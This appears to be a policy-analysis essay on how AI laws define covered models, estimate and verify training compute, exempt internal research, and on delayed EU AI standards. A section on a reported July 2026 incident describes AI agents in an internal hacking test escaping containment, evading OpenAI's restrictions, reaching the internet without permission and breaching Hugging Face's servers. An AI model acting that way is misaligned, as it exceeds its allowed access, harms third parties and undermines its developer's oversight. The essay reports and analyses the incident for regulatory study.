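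An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered any model trained with either more than 10^26 FLOP or enough compute that it should perform as well as such a model would have in 2024. The final version dropped the alternative and required both more than 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million. The first version would have covered more models as algorithms improved, while the final one would have covered fewer as computing got cheaper. New York's Act originally had a cost floor with the same effect. Removing it should make the Act broader in the long run, although removing the distillation clause made the Act narrower immediately.

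Newsom complained that SB 1047's focus on the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and gives no one the power to designate a model below it. A draft of SB 53 required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a catastrophic risk, but the final law omits that provision. The state now has to reassess its definitions every year, which is much weaker than the Commission's power to designate a model.

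Michigan's pending bill, H.B. 4668, has a trigger that none of the enacted laws uses. It would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute if their developer had also spent over $100 million on model development in the previous twelve months. This trigger fits research better than a revenue test because it counts what a company spends on building models. It also makes it harder for a developer to avoid coverage by splitting one large project into many small ones.

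On Schuett's criteria, the state laws are more precise and the AI Act is more flexible. Under the state laws, a numerical threshold largely determines whether a foundation model is covered, so a developer can predict this before training begins. In the EU, a developer just under the threshold can't be sure whether its model is covered. I expect most lawyers to prefer the states' approach and most safety researchers to prefer the EU's.

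The American threshold is ten times higher than the European one, but comparing the wording of the laws can't show which is set at the right level. Maldonado thinks there is "no strong technical basis" for either. Judging either threshold would require evidence about what models above and below it can do.

### Twenty other jurisdictions

Most governments have not set a numerical threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier developer of their own, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya, the UK and the EU. It lists 101 laws, guidelines and strategies that deal with general-purpose AI in some way. Only 42 define it or a similar concept, and only five of those are binding law. The other fifteen binding instruments impose duties without defining the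 class of models.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have a definition. Fifteen of these rely on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability threshold and a power to designate models. More than two thirds of the definitions don't mention the ability to do many different tasks, often because they define "generative AI" by its output, such as text or pictures. Such a definition covers a simple image generator and doesn't specify how capable a model must be.

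The survey's criteria come partly from the AI Act, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, so the EU was likely to score well. A missing definition also matters less in some of these laws than it seems to. One of Brazil's binding instruments, for example, governs how courts use AI, and courts don't need a definition to know that it applies to them. But a government that wanted to put duties on developers would find few foreign definitions to copy besides those of the EU, South Korea and the American states.

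### Whether research counts

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for research and prototyping before a model reaches the market. A developer could conclude that the Act does not cover anything it keeps in house. Even a commercial product might stay in house for a long time. OpenAI, for example, ran GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

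Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out the case against that conclusion. The Act applies to an AI system once its provider puts it "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. A system is a model together with the software and permissions that let it act. General-purpose models have to be "placed on the market" rather than put "into service", so Pistillo needs a further argument that the Act also covers the model within an internally used system.

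Pistillo finds support in Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Frontier developers usually work this way, because a model needs tools before it can do much. For example, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve runs on the company's Gemini models and has made training those models more efficient. The Commission's guidelines also support his reading, because they list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

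The first counter-argument is that few people would ordinarily say a company had put something on the market if only its own staff could use it. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model from the duties when it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Finally, EU courts don't let a recital override an article, a rule Pistillo himself invokes against a different recital that would have widened the research exemption. He can fairly reply that courts do let a recital clarify an unclear term, and that he uses Recital 97 only for that purpose.

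Pistillo's argument is fairly strong for a model that writes training code for the next commercial model, since that work is hard to describe as inessential to a product, but weaker for one that only drafts memos for the legal department. It is also unclear what use "in the Union" means for a model that runs in America, although he thinks the Act could apply if staff in a European office use the results.

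The scope of the exemption also depends on what "scientific" means. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither. Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production in a pilot plant counts as product research. By analogy, the Act would exempt a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, but not a model that a company uses to speed up product development. Developers would prefer a comparison with EU data-protection law, which interprets scientific research broadly to include technological development and privately funded work.

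*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their code and models online alongside a paper may fall under the Act, even though it is meant not to interfere with science. The exemptions could therefore cover a large company that keeps its work private but not a doctoral student who shares a model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents, which ran on OpenAI models with reduced safeguards, were looking for the answers to an internal test of their hacking ability. They ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, three days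 before a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents.

Two models took part in the Hugging Face incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes the main one as an internal-only research model that it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the research model had the "broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026).

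Commentators disagree about whether the AI Act covered the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Andrš argues that companies can't assume the Act doesn't cover a model just because the model stays in house. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the incident, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The last two views may be compatible. OpenAI describes only one of the two models as internal-only, so it could have owed a report because of the other.

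Pistillo's argument gives little reason to think the Act covers the research model. He separates internal use from the testing that comes before it, and accepts that the testing is arguably exempt. The model attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing it. Developers of systemic-risk models are expected to manage risks during development, but only for models the Act covers, and OpenAI had no plans to put this one on the market.

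The Act might also apply through Article 2(8), which doesn't exempt testing in the real world. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers are unsure how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world, but OpenAI never meant to test anything on them. Whether a court applied the Act might therefore depend on whether it looked at what happened or at what the company planned. OpenAI told the European AI Office about the incident anyway, which helped officials but didn't settle the legal question.

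The American laws handle OpenAI's research model better. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, even if the model is never sold. If OpenAI's model took more than 10^26 operations to train, it was legally a frontier model while it was still an experiment. None of the three states exempts corporate research. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research. That condition is easier to check than a developer's "sole purpose", though few universities could afford a training run of that size.

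The difficulty with the state laws is how they define the event. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

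Arnold and Llerena think the incident may meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets them all. The agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone. The condition about the test's purpose is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on another company. The link to catastrophe is the hardest to show, because these laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They also object that a company would often need a full investigation to know whether the conditions were met, even though a report is meant to start that investigation.

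### Internal use in the state laws

All three states also require large developers to send officials a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, even if no incident has occurred. The AI Act has no equally explicit duty for models used only within the company. Illinois goes further and forbids large developers from even developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file.

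The quality of the summaries depends on the quality of the assessments behind them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to do less rigorous ones, or none. They are also puzzled that some states restrict how officials can share what they learn about internal use, since the federal government is usually better placed to act on a threat to national security.

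Even an honest summary might not have given much warning. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the agents' communication with one another was, and they let the tests resume. Any summary OpenAI sent to California that week would probably have left out this communication.

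## Measurements: do compute and capability thresholds pick out the right models?

A compute threshold works only if officials can tell whether a model exceeds it, and if the models that exceed it are generally the ones that deserve attention. Most public evidence on both points comes from outside researchers, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

### How to estimate training compute

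Language models learn from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model itself consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, explain how to get from these two quantities to an estimate. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token:

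Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of these numbers by six gives an estimated training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but well under half the American threshold of 10^26.

The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, and this computation grows with the length of the passage. About 5% of Llama's training used very long texts. When Erben and colleagues allowed for this, they got 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6% more than the formula gives.

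You can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of top speed they achieved, usually between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of top speed, they would need about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a normal length for a large training run. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually give similar results, differing by a factor of two at most, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. They recommend that regulators rely mainly on the chip method, because it reveals less about a model's design, and ask for the other estimate as a check.

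Deciding what to count is harder. Many recent models are a "mixture of experts" and use only some of their parameters for each token, so only the active ones belong in the formula. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, which raises the question of how to count when one model helps to make another. If a developer combines ten models that took 10^25 FLOP each, the total could be 10^25 or 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, although they admit that a developer could hide compute this way. They would also exclude the compute another model uses to generate training data, even though one of the Act's recitals suggests that it should count. A developer near the threshold could choose whichever reading kept its model below it.

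### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, keeps a public list of models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It has 33 entries, but the newest models on it date from mid-2025, so the true number must be considerably higher by now. Epoch AI thinks another 22 models are below the threshold but isn't certain.

Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Only two models have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude figure is speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Because that range includes values on both sides of 10^26, outsiders couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4, one of the best-known models of 2025, was a frontier model under the definition California adopted that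 year.

When a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks. When the group tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the European threshold.

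An official list of general-purpose models with systemic risk would help. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish one and keep it up to date, while protecting confidential information. The Commission doesn't seem to have published the list yet.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projects the largest training run of each future year from trends in spending, chip performance and the length of runs. It assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed roughly as it has been since 2010, with a few models close to the largest and many far below it. It forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and competition, and about 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. These figures cover only models that companies announce, so they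 leave out research models kept inside the company.

In the middle scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, so the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds equals only about 18 months of growth. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, partly because they thought regulators should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch AI's forecast is about right, the higher threshold will cover more models than that almost immediately.

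A threshold that rises with the field would avoid this. Erben and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, only about 11 notable models released in 2030 would be above that level. But a moving threshold would exempt an existing model once someone else trained a big enough one, even though the existing model was as capable as ever.

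Whether a compute threshold should go up or down over time depends on its purpose. A regulator with few staff who wants early warning of new abilities should raise it as the largest models grow. A regulator who wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability should lower it, because developers will need less and less compute to reach that ability.

### How compute and capability come apart

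**More efficient algorithms.** Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continues, a level of performance that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of Griffin, an experimental Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard ones after training on less than a sixth of the tokens. By the formula above, that means less than a sixth of the compute for a model of the same size.

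DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as leading closed models such as GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took more than ten times as much compute to train.

**Reinforcement learning.** After pretraining, the main stage of training, developers often have a model attempt problems and then reinforce whatever worked. DeepSeek did this to V3 to make its R1 models, and an early version's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. This stage took about 100,000 chip-hours, or about 4% of the roughly 2.8 million used to train V3, and the total compute was still far below both thresholds.

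Developers have since put more into this stage, which also creates a measurement problem. The model must write many attempts for each lesson it learns, so a count of pretraining tokens misses much of the computation, which the chip method includes.

**Distillation.** DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, and it scored 72.6% in the same competition. A model of that size scored 47% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly instead. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take less than 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would in some cases add the compute the teacher model used to write answers for the student, but they would not add the compute used to train the teacher.

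**Thinking for longer.** Models can now spend extra computation on each answer, for example by trying several approaches and checking them. Charlie Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that this let a small model beat one 14 times its size on mathematics problems that the small model could already solve some of the time. It helped much less on the hardest problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the early reliance on pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and computation during use have become more important.

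This is particularly relevant to research inside companies, where a developer with spare chips can run a model on a problem for far longer than any customer would pay for. Training compute is fixed once training ends, so the internal copy and the customer's copy have the same legal status even though their abilities are quite different.

More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25. Yet an Epoch AI analyst, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues more broadly that more compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Cohere builds AI models and had an interest in looser rules, but later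 evidence has mostly supported this claim.

The gap between compute and capability is widest across different kinds of model. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none, which supports Governor Newsom's warning about small specialised models.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that a company might stop training just below the threshold to avoid regulation, and that its model would then make more errors than if training had continued. This seems unlikely among the leading companies, which are competing to have the best model, but it could matter for companies slightly behind.

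### Who checks the figures

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers to report their own compute, and that none had an independent technical way to verify the figures or detect undeclared training runs.

This may not matter much for a model at 5 × 10^26, whose developer can't plausibly claim to be below the threshold. It matters more for a company at 1.2 × 10^26 that would rather report 0.9. Several methods could help to catch it, though all of them have problems:

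- **Comparing the two estimates.** If a developer has to report both its chip use and its parameters and tokens, a large mismatch would suggest an error or a lie. But an honest mismatch can be as large as a factor of two, so this would miss a small understatement.
- **Cloud records.** Companies that rent out chips already record who used how many and for how long, and Ansari rates this method as ready to use. It doesn't cover developers that own their data centres or divide a training run among several providers.
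- **Recognising training from outside.** Software that looks at signals such as power draw and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who was trying to disguise the work.
- **Electricity use.** A large training run draws a lot of power for weeks, but so does a climate simulation.
- **Counters on the chips.** The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's software may be able to tamper with them. Secure counters could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.
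- **Unusual performance.** Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that do surprisingly well for their declared compute. DeepSeek-V3 would have stood out in this way, and an efficient design would have been an innocent explanation.
- **Whistleblowers.** Employees know how large a training run was, and legal protection would make it safer for them to say so.

Outsiders can also estimate how much compute a company could have used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from September 2026, does this for five leading developers, using power capacity, financial filings and analysis of data centres. The estimates combine research, training and everyday use, so they can't show the size of any one training run, but they roughly indicate who could cross a threshold. For example, xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s by July 2024. Running at 40% of top speed, it could pass 10^26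 FLOP in about a month.

None of the enforcement methods is good enough to settle a dispute close to the threshold. Ordinary domestic regulation doesn't need all of them to be, because a large company that files a false figure risks exposure by its own staff, as it does when it files false accounts. A treaty between rival countries would need much stronger evidence, and Ansari finds that the methods most useful for a treaty are the least developed.

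### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the best measure for deciding which models deserve further scrutiny. Compute is related to capability and easier to quantify than most alternatives, and outsiders can in principle check it.

The largest advantage of a compute threshold is that officials can apply it before a model is trained. A company that plans to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run calculates beforehand how much compute it will use. Erben and colleagues think that a developer would typically be sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the main training begins, and they recommend an initial notice earlier, once the developer has decided how to allocate its chips. Officials wouldn't learn much about the model from this notice, because the model wouldn't exist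 yet, but they could prepare to test it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, agrees that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training, when somebody could already steal or misuse it. He also argues that a compute threshold places little burden on the industry, since only a few companies could afford frontier training runs and each would do one or two a year. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. If 30 models pass 10^26 by the start of 2027, the group will still be small, but many of those models will be well behind the best.

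Epoch AI's test of its own method supports the defence. Benchmark scores predicted compute to within a factor of 2.2 on average, so compute and general capability must still be fairly closely related, at least among conventional models of a similar age. The relationship is close enough to tell a model at 10^24 from one at 10^26 most of the time, but not to show that a model at 1.1 × 10^26 is more capable than one at 0.9 × 10^26.

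These errors are acceptable in a filter if the models it selects are only examined more closely. The EU's presumption works roughly this way, but the American state laws have no equivalent second stage, so the argument for a filter doesn't fully support them.

### California's criteria and the alternatives

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. They published Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommends starting from the purpose of the rule. If legislators want to protect start-ups, they should exempt small companies. If they are worried about hacking, they should measure how well models hack. Bommasani and colleagues then add three practical criteria:

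- **When the figure becomes known.** A developer can't follow rules about training if it learns that they apply only after release.
- **How easily people can measure it.** If experts disagree about the method, implementation may stall.
- **Whether outsiders can check it.** When companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may decide that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues say that this happened with an earlier AI law in New York.

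They concluded that compute works best as a cheap initial filter and shouldn't be used alone. They also wanted governments to be able to replace the measure, not just change the threshold.

Capability thresholds fit the purpose of regulation best. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal for identifying the EU's "high-impact" models from their scores on a varied set of benchmarks. A statistical technique finds the pattern that best explains the differences in models' scores and turns it into an overall measure of capability. A threshold based on this measure would cover an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3, which a compute threshold misses.

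But benchmarks go out of date quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle environments, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A legal threshold of 50% would have covered no models in the spring and might have covered several by winter. The law would also have needed to specify which setup counted.

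Bommasani and colleagues compare capability thresholds with the American limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. That limit works because laboratories agree on how to measure lead, and testing a product doesn't change how much lead it contains. An AI developer controls its model's training and often the tests, so it could keep the model's score low if a low score meant fewer duties. Independent testers would make this harder, but they would need access to the model before release.

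**Relative thresholds** compare a model with its rivals. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad range of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, includes models that outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. These definitions don't need a new numerical threshold every year, and they cover capable models regardless of training method.

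Their weakness is that coverage depends on the speed of progress. If progress stalled, almost no model would beat the best of a year earlier, so few would be covered, although the leading models would be as powerful as before. If progress accelerated, many models would qualify. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks to catch specialised models. Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal AI centre develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, which would give the centre much influence over who must comply.

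**Impact thresholds**, such as a minimum number of users, suit concerns about how much society depends on a model. They are nearly useless for regulating research, because a model available only to its developer's staff has almost no users.

**Company thresholds** are the easiest to apply, but Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a fairly small organisation can build an influential model, and by headcount even OpenAI and Anthropic looked small next to established firms. A revenue test may also cover a large retailer that is only experimenting with AI. A few months later, California's legislature combined a compute threshold with a revenue test. This followed the advice not to use compute alone, but revenue is the kind of measure the experts had warned against.

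Spending on AI research, which Michigan's bill takes into account, is a better test than revenue but harder to measure. A conglomerate would have to separate AI research from the rest of its budget, and would have a reason to classify that research as something else wherever it could.

There is also a good argument for aiming some rules at companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's security, internal use of AI and decision-making, because tests of a single model can miss risks that come from how a company operates. It makes little sense for a company-wide duty, such as protecting whistleblowers or securing networks, to depend on the size of one training run.

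| Threshold | When it is known | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Roughly | Misses efficient, distilled and specialised models |
| Capability | After training | Yes, with access to the model | Benchmarks age, and results depend on the setup |
| Relative to the best model | After training | Yes, with access to the models | Coverage changes with the speed of progress |
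| Number of users | After release | Sometimes | Misses internal use |
| Company revenue | Any time | Yes, from accounts | Says little about AI |
| AI research spending | Any time | Only if accounts separate it | Companies can relabel spending |

The table suggests using more than one measure. A regulator could use compute or research spending to decide who must report and allow testing, and use the test results to decide who needs stricter controls. This would cost more than using a single measure, but the most expensive work would involve only a few models.

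### Where danger begins

These studies measure compute against benchmark scores, so none of them shows how much compute makes a model dangerous. No one has comparable data on compute and harm. Erben and colleagues write that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood".

The EU's compute threshold was probably meant to include the most advanced models at the time of drafting. According to Maldonado, no model on the market had passed the American threshold of 10^26 when it first appeared in 2023. Both thresholds reflect the state of the industry in a particular year, and neither came from an experiment showing that models below it were safe and models above it were dangerous.

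Such an experiment would be hard to design, because danger also depends on things outside the model. A helpful-only version of a model takes nearly the same compute as the public version, but will assist with crimes that the public version refuses to help with. A model that can find software flaws is more dangerous before defenders have used a similar model to fix them. Erben and colleagues note that older models may become less risky as society adapts, which is an argument for raising a threshold even as algorithms improve.

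Regulators will therefore make mistakes in both directions and would benefit from a quick way to correct them. Brundage and colleagues discuss letting technically knowledgeable officials quickly exempt developers whose systems turn out to pose little risk. The same officials would also need a power like the Commission's to include a model below the threshold.

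## The record of standards bodies on AI

A threshold can determine which developers have legal duties, but it doesn't define a good risk assessment or a secure network. In most industries, technical standards supply that detail. Standards bodies have published dozens of documents on AI, but very few cover frontier models, and the EU postponed part of the AI Act partly because the standards meant to support it were late.

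### How a standard is made

Two committees do most of the formal standards work on AI. SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), works on international standards. JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, works on European ones.

A European standard usually starts with a proposal, which a committee accepts or rejects. A working group of experts then writes successive drafts. Once the committee is satisfied, it puts the draft out to public enquiry, and anyone in a member country can comment through their national standards body. The working group goes through the comments, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the text.

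After a harmonised standard is published, European Commission officials review it against the AI Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Experts usually join through a national body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, which may charge a membership fee. In a working group they speak for themselves and their employers. In the full committee, each national delegation presents a position that its members agreed at home, and only the national bodies vote. EU law also provides for four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, which can attend and comment.

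Standards committees work by consensus, which allows some disagreement as long as no important participant keeps objecting. A participant who can afford to attend every meeting for three years therefore has a large advantage.

### Management standards and measurement standards

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management standard, so it prescribes a process. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify omitting any of them. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025.

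The certificate shows that a company has a working system for managing AI. It gives little information about how dangerous the company's models are, because the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

A measurement standard specifies a test precisely enough for two laboratories to get the same result, and a performance standard adds a pass mark. AI has some measurement standards, mostly for narrow tasks. One ISO/IEC series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, and JTC 21 is drafting methods for testing computer vision. Such tests are feasible because an image either contains a pedestrian or doesn't, and people can label thousands of images in advance.

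It is much harder to write a standard test of whether a model could evade its developer's controls or help someone make a pathogen. The result depends on the tools and time that the testers give the model. If the committee publishes the questions, developers can train on them, and publishing the answers to some questions would be dangerous. Nobody has agreed on a pass mark either. Committees also find it easier to agree on a process than on a test, because a company can promise to assess a risk without accepting that its product might fail a test.

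By July 2026, SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government. The main published standards cover terminology, data quality, transparency and management. Those closest to frontier AI, such as guidance on the risks of generative AI, were still in development.

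Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that the usual focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". But process still matters, because a good procedure for passing warnings between teams, of the kind a management standard requires, might have helped OpenAI's staff stop the Hugging Face agents earlier.

### The late European standards

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten topics, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025. The request came more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the experts had to start work while politicians were still changing the text.

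A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 caused much of the early delay. American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use it as the quality-management standard for the AI Act, according to an expert quoted in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year.

The European Commission eventually ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, mainly because it defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could weigh harm to other people's rights against its own profits. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard, EN 18286.

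In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Two months later the standards bodies said the work would probably continue into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission issued a revised request in June 2025. Official sources differ on the new deadline. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while slides held by the Council of the EU give August 2026. JTC 21 missed both dates for nearly all the standards.

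CEN and CENELEC then took emergency measures. In September 2025 they put new AI projects on hold unless the Commission had requested them, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

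The December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The working group on risk management was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions, and the group on datasets was asking for more contributions.

| Standard | Plan or position in December 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
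|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Public enquiry until 22 January | Published in July, cited in October |
| Logging | Enquiry expected in January, in one draft with transparency and human oversight | Enquiry in May, as a separate draft |
| Risk management | Draft due in mid-December | Unfinished in October |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned by February | Unfinished in October |
| Cybersecurity | Major redraft after the Commission's review | Unfinished in October |
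| Datasets and bias | Working drafts expected by early 2026 | Unfinished in October |

The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), reached public enquiry about four months late, according to its date. JTC 21 had split a combined draft into three, which may explain some of the delay.

EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to be finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it specifies how providers of AI systems should set up, run and maintain a quality-management system. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the Commission's first request. JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July, but many were reports or covered other subjects, such as the skills a professional AI ethicist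 needs.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, were due to apply from August 2026. By late 2025 it was clear that most companies would have no harmonised standards to follow by that date. Companies could still have complied without them, but each would have had to work out for itself what the law meant by adequate human oversight or suitable data.

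In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have applied these duties only once standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if they were not. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament adopted a version for AI that uses fixed dates. The duties now start in December 2027 for most high-risk uses and in August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as machinery. The European Parliament briefing gives missing standards as one reason for the postponement.

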